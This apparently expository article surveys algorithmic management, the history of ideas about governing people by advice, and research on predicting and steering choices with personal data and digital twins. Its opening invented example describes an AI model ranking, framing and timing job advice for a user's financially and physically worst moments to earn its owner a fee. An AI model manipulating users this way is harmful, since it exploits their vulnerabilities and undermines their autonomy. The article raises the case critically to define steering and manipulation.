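# Algorithmic management of people: predicting and steering choices through data and advice

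## What does it mean to manage people by advice rather than force?

Algorithmic management, broadly defined, is the use of algorithms and data about people to direct their choices. Some writers expect it to work mostly without force. They think people will remain free to ignore a machine's recommendations but will follow them because they have come to believe the machine knows better than they do. Whether these writers are right is largely an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret until a few everyday words are defined. One invented example can define most of them.

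Ana is a hospital nurse who wants to change jobs. Her AI assistant has access to three years of her bank records, the sleep data from her watch, her calendar and her messages. She asks it which of five openings to take, and it recommends a post at a private clinic. That may be excellent advice, but suppose the clinic pays the assistant's owner a fee for every nurse who signs up. The owner can raise the odds that Ana picks the clinic without removing any job from the list. The assistant puts the clinic first, with the application form already filled in. It gives the pay as a monthly sum after tax and doesn't mention the night shifts until the fourth paragraph. It begins its description of a health centre job with the forty-minute bus ride, because Ana often complains about buses in her messages. It raises the subject on the evening after her rent goes out, when her balance is at its lowest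 and she has slept badly. Every statement is true, and all five jobs remain open and no harder to choose than before. *Steering* means changing what someone chooses, in a direction set by the one who steers, while leaving every option open.

### Threats, bonuses, nudges and advice

The owner also has cruder methods. Threatening to send Ana's health records to every employer in town unless she takes the clinic job would be *coercion*, because the threat makes her other options so bad that she cannot reasonably choose them. An *incentive* also changes what the options are worth, but it leaves her a real choice. If the owner offers her $2,000 for signing, she can weigh the money like any other feature of the job, and if she turns it down she is no worse off than before the offer.

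A *nudge* changes how options are presented but leaves the options, and how hard or expensive they are to choose, more or less unchanged. The clinic's place at the top of the list and the completed form are both nudges, because Ana can scroll down and fill in another form in ten minutes. *Persuasion* works through reasons she can examine, such as a comparison of staff turnover at the clinic and the health centre, with figures she can check.

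*Manipulation* is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing, and a message timed for a bad night after rent day seems to fit. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden, whether it requires a falsehood or can merely exploit a weakness, and whether the manipulator must intend it. Requiring intent is awkward for software, because if the owner trains the assistant simply to get as many recommendations accepted as possible, it may learn to send messages after rent day without anybody having chosen that timing.

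*Advice* is a recommendation that a person can ignore without penalty. Because this definition depends only on what happens when she refuses, advice overlaps with most other forms of influence. "Take the clinic job" is advice whether it is meant to help Ana or to earn the owner a fee. It can come with a sound argument, a nudge or manipulation, and Ana may have no way to tell which.

The condition about penalties also separates two senses of "algorithmic management". In the established sense, the term means software that assigns, guides, rates or disciplines workers, such as an app that hands out deliveries and lowers a courier's score after a refusal. In the wider sense, the person need not work for anyone, and the algorithm may influence her solely through her belief that it is well informed. The legal scholar Karen Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* defines the related term in its title as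 decision-making systems that continually collect data to manage risk or alter behaviour, and that refine their own operation towards a goal fixed in advance. This definition does not depend on penalties, so it covers both Ana and the courier.

### From the governing machine to the hypernudge

The idea is older than the data it now depends on. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines. In the review, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would gather information on, for example, production and markets, use the average psychology of human beings to work out what was likely to happen next, and find the most favourable decision. Dubarle based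 his picture of politics on game theory. With such a machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every game and could make anyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan. It would do this merely by playing the game, "without outside violence".

A choice between ruin and co-operation looks more like coercion than advice, whatever Dubarle thought about violence. What he wrote next, about stability, is closer to Ana's assistant. Dubarle doubted that the machine's forecasts would hold, because people react to results and change the way they play. His example was the failure of the Gallup poll in that year's American election. He saw only two conditions that would make the game stable. One was that most players should be unaware enough of what was going on (his word is *inconscience*, "ignorance" in Wiener's English version) for skilled players to exploit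 them. The other was enough good will for people to hand their decisions to one or a few privileged players. This good will is close to *deference*, which here means adopting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement because one thinks the machine is better informed.

Wiener quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised) but saw a different danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried that some people might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or might govern by political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought people had so far been protected because the machine could not account for how widely human situations vary. It could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences among individuals had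 shrunk to nothing. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) treats the episode as a dystopia from the birth of computing. Dubarle's machine relied on average psychology, whereas Ana's assistant uses her own bank records, and everyone who has revived the idea since Wiener has assumed that data about individuals removes the protection he was counting on.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", also from 1950, great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. Nobody enforces their instructions, and some powerful executives have begun to ignore them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that this makes no difference. The Machines add each act of disobedience to the data for the next problem, so a Machine can estimate how far and in which direction an executive will stray, and adjust its next answer so that he strays onto the best course. (If Ana always distrusted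 the first suggestion and took the second, the owner would list the clinic second.) Calvin concedes that she is guessing, and the story is not a pure case of advice, because the Machines also arrange for their opponents to lose their posts. Still, unlike Dubarle, Asimov noticed that good enough prediction makes it possible to steer people who don't defer to the advice.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a utopia based on control without force. Its founder, Frazier, has built a community that shapes its members' wants from childhood. When a visitor asks whether children who miss a picnic feel jealous, the question puzzles the woman in charge, and Frazier takes her puzzlement as proof that they seldom do. Time's 1971 article *Skinner's Utopia* quotes Frazier's description of the one idea of his life: "The control of human behavior." Skinner later argued in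 his own name, in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), that guidance is effective only to the extent that it controls, and that even arranging an opportunity is a form of control if it makes the behaviour more likely. By that standard, Ana's assistant controls her as soon as it sorts the list. Yet she may have lost no freedom in Skinner's sense, because, as *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* explains, he treated the absence of control in practice as the absence of *aversive* control, which works by punishment or threat. The B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020) quotes him from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* as saying, "There are certain kinds of control under which people feel perfectly free." Whether feeling free is enough is a contested moral question.

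Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, offered a milder programme in *Nudge* (2008). Options always appear in some order, often with a default, so whoever designs the form or the shelf influences what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein called this designer a choice architect and argued that choice architects should serve people's interests as those people see them, and make it easy to opt out. Their typical nudge is the same for everybody and does not change. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described nudges that differ from person to person and change over time. She focuses more on software that guides human decisions than on machines that make the decisions. According to the abstract of *Hypernudge*, these techniques reveal correlations that nobody would otherwise observe, and so shape the information around a choice in the direction the choice architect prefers.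 For example, putting a clinic at the top of every nurse's list is a nudge, but it becomes a hypernudge if the list rearranges itself because one nurse has scrolled past the clinic twice. The philosopher John Danaher, who had been writing about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, found in IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* that Yeung had reached much the same worry about human agency from a different starting point.

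The historian Yuval Noah Harari offers the boldest version. He built a theory of authority on the slogan that algorithms know people better than they know themselves, which he did not invent. *Better than they know themselves* (2025) collects examples about Google from 2014 and about Facebook from 2015. In *Homo Deus* (2017), a talk on his book of that name, Harari said that authority once came from God, then from human feelings, and was now passing to whoever holds the data. His example was a driver who follows instinct instead of Google Maps, gets stuck in traffic, and after a few such afternoons stops consulting instinct. He expected the same to happen with what to study, whom to date and how to vote, and argued that the algorithm need only be better than the average human, not perfect. He told the audience that these were possibilities, not forecasts. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is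 Worried About Our Souls*, he added that people keep the right to refuse each recommendation but lose the ability to decide without it, so authority shifts in practice though not in theory.

Harari's argument from maps to careers is weaker than he makes it sound. A driver learns within minutes whether a map's advice was good and can test it again the next day, whereas Ana will need years to judge the clinic and will never learn how the health centre would have turned out. People get very little of this feedback when choosing a job, so if they do defer to machines on that choice, much of their trust must come from something else, perhaps the machine's reputation, its fluency, or simply the thought of how much data it has.

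### Four claims, and how they depend on one another

Behind the idea stand four claims that researchers can test separately.

The first is that data about Ana are enough to predict what she will choose. "Knowing her better than she knows herself" could mean predicting her choice more accurately than she could, or picking the job that would suit her better. A system might do one and fail at the other.

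The next claim, *steering*, is that a system that predicts choices can also change them. The chance that Ana takes the clinic job is p₀ if the assistant lists the five openings neutrally and p₁ if it presents them the owner's way. A forecaster needs only p₀, but the owner needs the difference, p₁ − p₀, which records of what nurses did when nobody was steering them may not show. A very accurate forecast may even mean that Ana has already made up her mind, which would make her harder to steer.

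*Deference* is the claim that people adopt a machine's recommendation because they think it is better informed. The last claim, the *added power of personal data*, is that advice fitted to Ana influences her more than the best general advice the same assistant could give a nurse. If p₁ is 40 per cent with her records and 39 per cent without them, the assistant is persuasive, but its knowledge of her adds only one percentage point.

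A chain like this can break at any link, and *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) gives an example of a break at prediction. Someone chooses between two options a hundred times. A designer must attach exactly 25 rewards to each option, which allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules, and wants the chooser to pick option 1 as often as possible. Dan and Loewenstein simulated a chooser who learns the value of each option from past rewards according to a standard mathematical model. A schedule optimised for that model drew 64 per cent of choices to option 1, where chance would give 50. A rule of thumb, which put option 1's rewards at the start and option 2's at the end, drew 55 per cent. A schedule optimised for the wrong model drew 53 per cent, less than the rule of thumb. Letting the schedule adapt after every choice raised the result to 70 per cent with the right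 model, but produced only 52 per cent with the wrong one. The simulation shows that the power to steer choices can depend heavily on having the right model of the chooser, but because the chooser was a computer program, it doesn't show how well any model fits real people.

But not every version of the idea needs all four claims. Calvin's Machines don't need people to defer to them. Conversely, if a user accepts whatever an assistant recommends, its owner can easily steer her without knowing anything about her. Harari's version needs all four claims because its machines use knowledge of each individual to manage them. If personal data added nothing, his version would fail, but a trusted assistant could still influence a great many people by giving everyone the same slanted advice.

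Researchers can check predictions against what people went on to do, but testing whether advice changes people's choices requires a randomised experiment. Chance alone decides who receives the advice, so the two groups differ beforehand only by luck. If their choices then differ by more than luck would explain, the advice caused the difference on average, but the experiment can't show what any one person would have done without the advice.

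## How well can data predict what a person will do?

Predicting a person can mean several things, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Ana's assistant might use her records to infer a stable trait, such as how anxious or sociable she is. The trait already exists, so the assistant only has to detect it from the data. The assistant might instead forecast whether she will still be a nurse in six years and what she will earn, which depends on events that have not happened yet. Or it might predict her next choice, such as which of the five job descriptions she will open first. That choice is a minute away, but it may depend on a passing mood, and she might choose differently if she saw the same list again tomorrow.

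The assistant's owner mostly needs to predict choices, but the most thorough public research is about predicting life outcomes years ahead, and its results are mostly poor.

### How to score a prediction

To compare predictions of income with predictions of height or school grades, researchers need a score that doesn't depend on the units. A common one is *R²*, the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Suppose four nurses stay in their new jobs for 1, 3, 5 and 7 years. A forecaster who knows nothing about them as individuals guesses the average, 4 years, for everyone. These guesses miss by 3, 1, 1 and 3 years, and the squares of the misses add up to 20. A model that uses the nurses' records predicts 2, 4, 4 and 6 years, missing by one year each time, so its squared misses add up to 4.

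R² = 1 − (model's squared misses ÷ squared misses from guessing the average) = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8

A perfect model would have an R² of 1, a model no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has an R² below 0. A low R² reduces the typical error by even less than it appears to. The forecaster's typical miss is 2.24 years (the square root of the average squared miss), and a model with an R² of 0.03 would shorten it by about twelve days.

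Some studies report a *correlation* instead, which runs from −1 to 1. It shows whether people with higher predictions also tend to have higher outcomes, even if every prediction is too high. Its square is the highest R² that rescaling the predictions could give, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.04. Whichever score researchers use, they have to test the model on people whose outcomes weren't used to build it, because a flexible enough model can memorise the outcomes it was built on.

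### Reading traits from Facebook

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the study that made trait prediction famous. They collected the Facebook likes of tens of thousands of volunteers and trained statistical models to infer private attributes from those likes, including political views, sexual orientation and personality test scores. Few likes reveal these attributes directly, so the method combines many likes, each of which shifts the odds slightly. To train the models, researchers need both the likes and the true attributes of a large group of people.

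Inferring a person's traits is not enough to predict their choices. If the assistant infers that Ana is anxious, its owner still has to know how anxious nurses respond to an advertisement for a private clinic, and they won't all respond the same way.

A language model can process a person's posts and fill in a personality test on their behalf, without first learning from other people's scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Facebook posts, a 60-question test and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The posts did not reliably make the answers more accurate than the models' default answers without posts. The models did best for people near the middle of each scale, presumably because the models' answers tended to stay near the middle, and more text didn't steadily reduce the error. GPT-4 filled in the test consistently,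 especially for extraversion and neuroticism, when it was given a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, so its difficulty seems to lie in inferring the traits from the posts. Both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were old by 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Life outcomes years ahead

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes in children's lives at age 15 from survey answers collected between birth and age 9. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best prediction of one outcome, the child's average school grade, reached an R² of 0.19, with 12,942 variables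 and 2,121 children to learn from. Across the six outcomes, the winning entries only modestly beat a regression with four variables picked by an expert.

Those six outcomes may have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) applied one automated procedure to 484 outcomes from the same study. These included household income, whether the teenager had taken honours classes or sold drugs, how many school days began with breakfast, and whether an interviewer found the home dark inside. The predictors were again data from birth to age 9, now more than 15,000 variables after cleaning. For each outcome, the researchers built up to 15,160 models by combining 17 types of model, each under many settings, with several ways of preparing the data and selecting up to 50 variables. The best of so many models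 will score well partly by luck, so the researchers picked each winner on one part of the data and scored it on another, rotating the parts so that every family was in the final test once.

The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the winning procedure did no better than guessing the average. A few were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. The most predictable outcomes mostly change slowly or follow a steady course, so a measurement at age 9 provides much of the information needed to predict them.

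Comparison with a simple model casts more doubt on the idea that algorithms find hidden patterns in rich personal data. For every outcome, Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a regression with just one variable, chosen by computer for having the strongest link to the outcome. The winning procedure's median gain over this one-variable model was 0.01. In the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. For 31 per cent of outcomes the single variable did better, because with so few families the model that won the selection round was not always the best in the final test. Height showed one of the largest gains, 0.29, but two variables were enough to match the winner. The single variable, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33, which rose to 0.62 when the researchers added by hand the child's height relative to others at age 9.

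Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (median 0.11) than outcomes about the teenagers themselves (0.02). Scales that combine several questions, such as a measure of material hardship, were also easier to predict (0.06) than other outcomes (0.02). Combining questions lets chance variation cancel out, so a family's general level of hardship is easier to predict than whether it missed one particular bill. Similarly, Ana's general taste in jobs should be easier to predict than her reaction to one advertisement on one evening.

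Cantrell and colleagues note several limits of their study. They used one survey of one generation of children, with a six-year gap between the last predictor and the outcome. They applied standard methods mechanically, and a specialist working on a single outcome might do better, although their procedure roughly matched the Challenge's winners on the outcomes both studies covered. They also used only 2,121 families, half of the total, and kept the rest for a later check. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models learned from and predicted the same generation, whereas a working system has to predict a future in which old patterns may no longer hold.

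### Would a whole country's records help?

National registers hold far more people than any survey, and newer methods can use the order and timing of events in each record. The best-known example is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues published in 2024. They turned the records of millions of Danes into sequences of events, such as jobs and diagnoses, and trained a model on them much as language models are trained on words. They used it to predict, among other things, who would die early.

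Researchers have since tested successors to life2vec directly against older methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026, *Births are difficult to predict*) organised a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a survey of 1,382 people, while in the other a smaller group used registers covering the whole population, with about four million people to learn from.

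The contest scored models by *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of the people it picks out who really become parents. The best register model, an ensemble of decision trees (an established method), found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked out had one, for an F1 of 0.59. A version of life2vec tuned for the task scored 0.57, as did a large language model that received each life written out as text. All three did far better than a regression on basic demographic facts, which scored 0.19, so the registers contain a lot of information, but the elaborate models extracted no more of it than the trees did. Training on more people would not help much either, since the trees improved little after the first 100,000.

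The best survey model scored 0.76 after training on data from about a thousand people. This score is not strictly comparable with the register model's, because births were more common among the survey's respondents, but after Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model still scored 0.63. Its predictions also had smaller errors than the register model's when both were tested on the same people. The survey's main advantage was that it recorded whether and when people intended to have children. A regression on those intentions alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey models beat it. Stated intentions were the most valuable information in this contest, although the best model did improve on them. This counts against the slogan that algorithms know people better than they know themselves.

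Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much of the remaining error comes from biological luck. In the simulated population, births depended only on age, partnership and intentions, plus luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model that had all three facts scored between 0.88 and 0.96 under the conditions of the register task, depending on how many simulated births resulted from failed contraception. Biological luck therefore rules out perfect prediction, but it explains only a small part of the gap between 0.59 and 1. The rest comes from missing data, imperfect methods and kinds of chance that the simulation left out.

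### Why lives are hard to predict

Lundberg and colleagues went back to the families of the Fragile Families study to see what the algorithms had missed. They interviewed 73 people in 40 families and deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the Challenge's best algorithm. To organise what they heard, they used a standard formula that splits the error of any prediction into two parts. Let Y be the outcome, X everything in a person's record, and f(X) the model's prediction:

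average of (Y − f(X))² = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (E[Y | X] − f(X))²

Here E[Y | X] is the true average outcome among people with identical records, and Var(Y | X) is how much those people's outcomes vary. The last term is *learning error*, the distance between the prediction and that true average. Better algorithms and more people to learn from can reduce it. The term before it is *irreducible error*. If two children have the same record up to age 9 and different grades at 15, any algorithm must give them the same prediction and be wrong about at least one. Only different data or a different task can reduce this error.

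Some prediction error is irreducible because it comes from events after the last measurement. A boy whom Lundberg and colleagues call Charles attended school online, usually in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term being predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother found out and ended the arrangement. A girl called Bella had a settled childhood until her father died, and she later dropped out of high school. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. Other errors arose because the study had omitted something that mattered to a particular child or had recorded it only in broad categories. But the interviews did not reveal a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions for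 everyone.

Charles's case also shows why these results are weak evidence about short-term prediction. A system with access to the basement computer during that term could have forecast his grades quite well, because it would have had a log of his games. The algorithm failed because of the six-year gap. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that tiny errors grow over time in chaotic systems, so prediction can work over short periods and fail over long ones. Weather is a familiar example. Lives may not be chaotic in the mathematical sense, but a longer gap leaves more time for a death, a new job or a move to the basement. Very little can intervene if Ana is going to choose a job description in the next minute.

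Even when the gap is short, Ana may be undecided or answer carelessly, and a prediction of her next answer cannot be more reliable than her answers are. Researchers who study short-term prediction therefore need to measure how consistently each person answers the same question.

### Digital twins and test-retest consistency

In this field, a *digital twin* is a model that is given one person's past answers or behaviour and is meant to respond as that person would. Most twins need no special training. Researchers write what they know about the person into a language model's instructions, then ask the model a new question.

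Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built the data set on which many later studies rely. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took almost two and a half hours per person. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, gave the model the rest, and asked it to fill in the missing ones. At least two weeks later, they asked the same people those 88 questions again. The agreement between people's first and second answers, called *test-retest consistency*, serves as a benchmark for the twin.

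The accuracy score measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer. On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale, it loses points in proportion to the distance. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 83 per cent. The twins averaged 71.7 per cent, and the people's own second answers averaged 81.7 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives about 88 per cent, the kind of figure that headlines report. That figure is the twins' score relative to the people's own, not the share of answers that a twin gets right. Even the 81.7 per cent doesn't mean that people repeated their exact answer on about 82 per cent of the items, because a near miss on a scale still earns most of a point.

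Random guessing does surprisingly well on this score. It matches half of all yes-or-no answers, and two random points on a long scale lie on average only a third of its length apart. In *Twin-2K-500*, random answers scored 59.2 per cent. By the same division, random guessing is 72 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. A fairer measure is how far the twins get from random guessing towards human consistency:

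(71.7 − 59.2) ÷ (81.7 − 59.2) = 12.5 ÷ 22.5 ≈ 56 per cent

So the twins do much better than chance, and they are also much further from copying a person than 88 per cent suggests.

The other well-known twins were built from interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the twins matched people's answers to a major social survey 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the paper. The twins scored 83 per cent with the interview alone, 86 per cent with survey answers added, and 74 per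 cent with only demographic facts such as age and sex. By these figures, the twins were about nine points more accurate with the interview than with demographic facts alone. In economic games, where people decide what to do with money, the figure was 66 per cent.

### What would guessing the typical answer score?

If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, a model can easily beat random guessing by predicting that each person will agree, without using any data about them. A serious test of a twin therefore has to compare it with a model that gives everyone the typical answer.

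The closest thing to such a test is a set of 19 new studies by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* survey back and put the same questions to them and their digital twins. The questions covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward automated hiring to willingness to share news articles. They also tested the same language model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

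| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the improvement over random guessing came from what the language model had already learned about how people generally answer. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers raised accuracy by only 0.014, and using the full record instead of demographic facts alone made no statistically reliable difference. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without personal data than to those of the people they were meant to represent, and they varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The best correlation Peng and colleagues obtained with other models, including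 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.232.

The correlations nonetheless rose with each addition of personal data, and this matters more for steering people than one would guess from the accuracy column. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model with their full records might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the second model ranks the two people correctly. An owner who wants to know which nurses to approach first needs only the ranking. A correlation of 0.197 gives a very rough ranking, but even that may be worth money across a million users.

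Several studies from 2026 support the view that twins give answers close to the typical one. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two language models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents to a European survey, including each person's country and personal values, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to 15 questions about attitudes. They also estimated the typical answer of real people with each profile. The models' answers correlated with the typical answers at 0.59 and 0.55, but with the individuals' own answers at only 0.28 and 0.26. Some of this gap is unavoidable because people with the same profile disagree. Predicting the typical answer for each profile would have given a correlation of only 0.44 with the individuals' answers. The models scored well below that, though the comparison slightly favors the estimates, which drew on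 other respondents' answers to the same questions.

Suchecki and Florès also found that the models' answers look so regular because they depend heavily on a person's profile. The profile accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 19 per cent in human answers. People with the same values and background give different answers far more often than their simulated twins do. Running the model again for the same person added some variation, but it did not reproduce what was particular to that person.

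The difference between predicting people in general and predicting a particular person is clearest in experiments. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500* in which two groups had seen different versions of a question. In one, changing the wording from gains to losses moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) and the digital twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins predicted the average effect reasonably well. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. A designer could use the twins to learn that a certain wording works on people, but would learn almost nothing about which people would respond unusually strongly to it.

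Sometimes the twins got the average wrong as well, because the language models had facts that most people lack. Toubia and colleagues showed people a high or a low number, then asked them to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Seeing such a number normally pulls people's estimates towards it, but it had no effect on the twins, almost 99 per cent of which gave the correct answer, 54. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the *Twin-2K-500* tests with several models, including the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, about the same as the original. Correlations between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

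Kinzinger and Hartmann report a much better result. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for four decades and asks each person hundreds of questions. On 183 questions held back from the twins, accuracy reached 78.8 per cent and the correlation reached 0.59, three times the figure of Peng and colleagues. Both numbers are the best from 60 combinations of model and method, so they are somewhat inflated. But the main reason for the difference is probably that the hidden questions came from the same survey as the visible ones, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. If a twin's instructions include a person's income, job and past satisfaction, many other questions about work and money become easy to answer. Personal data seem to help a lot when they bear directly on the next question, but rather little when the model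 has to infer a whole character from them. Ana's complaints about buses, for example, are a good guide to how she will react to a forty-minute bus ride but a poor guide to whether she will like the clinic's manager.

### Choices a minute away

Surveys collect opinions, mostly one at a time. To predict a series of actions, researchers can train a model on records of people making choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, published in 2025. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the team further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The records list the choices in order, so the model can use what a participant has just done to predict what they will do next. Centaur's predictions improved for participants whose data it had not trained on and for new tasks.

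Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins with Centaur instead of GPT. They suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model underlying Centaur, the way they presented the questions, or the difference between their questions and Centaur's training data. In 2026, Binz and colleagues published a larger set of tests, Psych-201. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour. They also found that telling a chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of that person's choices. Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur explains how people think.

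Centaur's success and the twins' weakness are compatible. In a typical laboratory task, a person makes dozens of similar choices in a row, and the last few are strong evidence of the next one. A twin has to predict the answer to a new question using only answers to other questions. There is also good evidence that models can predict how people in general will behave in situations that are new to them. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built AI agents from human play in a few related games and used them to predict people's initial play in 1,500 new ones. On average, the agents predicted better than standard game theory models. It remains hard to predict how a particular person will differ from others in a situation with little relevant history.

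Companies often have the relevant history. A shopping or video platform has records of what a user looked at, skipped and bought, often from the same session. It has to predict only the next click, and it learns within seconds whether it was right. By Lundberg and colleagues' reasoning, this should be about the most favourable setting for prediction. Public research covers this setting least, because firms mostly keep such data from outside researchers. Cantrell and colleagues used a survey, and Kinzinger and Hartmann used their German panel as a stand-in for the customer records and loyalty-scheme data that companies hold.

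The published results therefore cannot show how well a large platform predicts its users, and the poor results for life outcomes are no reason to think that it predicts them badly. But a high accuracy figure from a company would need the same scrutiny as the figures for digital twins. Most users may click on the first item in a list whoever they are, and the company chooses that item, so some of its correct predictions may be of behaviour it has caused. To judge how much the personal data improve the predictions, an outsider would need to know how often the company would have been right by predicting the most popular item for everyone.

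## Can a machine that predicts choices also steer them?

A perfect forecast of what people will do can still be useless to someone who wants to change it. Suppose the owner of Ana's assistant is thinking of sending nurses a late-evening message about the clinic job, and that four of them would behave like this:

| Nurse | Takes the job without the message | Takes the job with the message |
|---|---|---|
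| Ana | No | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | No | No |
| Dev | Yes | No |

The message wins Ana over and puts Dev off, perhaps because he dislikes being pressed. It doesn't change Bruno's or Carla's decision. A forecaster who had studied only nurses without the message might predict the middle column perfectly, and the owner still wouldn't know whom to contact. Contacting the likely takers, Bruno and Dev, loses Dev. Contacting the likely refusers gains Ana, but the forecast doesn't distinguish her from Carla. Contacting all four gains Ana and loses Dev, so the average effect is zero, even though the message changes two of the four decisions.

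What the owner needs to predict is the difference between the two columns for each nurse. No record can contain it, since each nurse either gets the message or doesn't. The best substitute is an experiment that messages a random half of a large group and then compares nurses with similar records:

effect for nurses with records x = share taking the job among those messaged − share among those not messaged

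The result is still only an average for nurses like Ana. It is harder to estimate than a forecast because the effects are usually small, so chance errors in the two shares can easily exceed the difference between them.

### Who should get a reminder?

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compares forecasts of behaviour with estimates of a real campaign's effects. In 2017, 25,167 students at three New York community colleges had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. A random half received texts and emails with reminders, tips and offers of help. About 43 per cent of them filed by the deadline, against 37 per cent of the others. Athey and colleagues used these results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had contacted only half of the students.

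Contacting only the half of students with the largest estimated effects would have produced about 68 per cent of the total gain, compared with 50 per cent for a randomly chosen half. Contacting the students least likely to file did very poorly, although they might seem to need the reminders most. Students who had dropped out during the year, for example, responded less than those still enrolled. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2018 study by Ascarza on companies trying to keep customers from leaving. Targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those whom the campaign was most likely to sway.

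The forecasts still had some use. The preferred policy, which produced around 75 per cent of the gain, gave priority to students whose forecast chance of filing was neither high nor low. One simple model that leads to this policy assumes a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student's chance rises from 50 to 57 per cent, but only from 5 to 6 or from 95 to 96. A forecast can therefore help steer choices if one knows how people's responses vary with it, which in this case took an experiment to learn.

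Even then, the preferred policy would have raised the filing rate by only about 1.6 percentage points compared with reminding a random half. The analysis also found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone, so a college that could send them for free would do best to send them to everyone.

### Practising on an imitation

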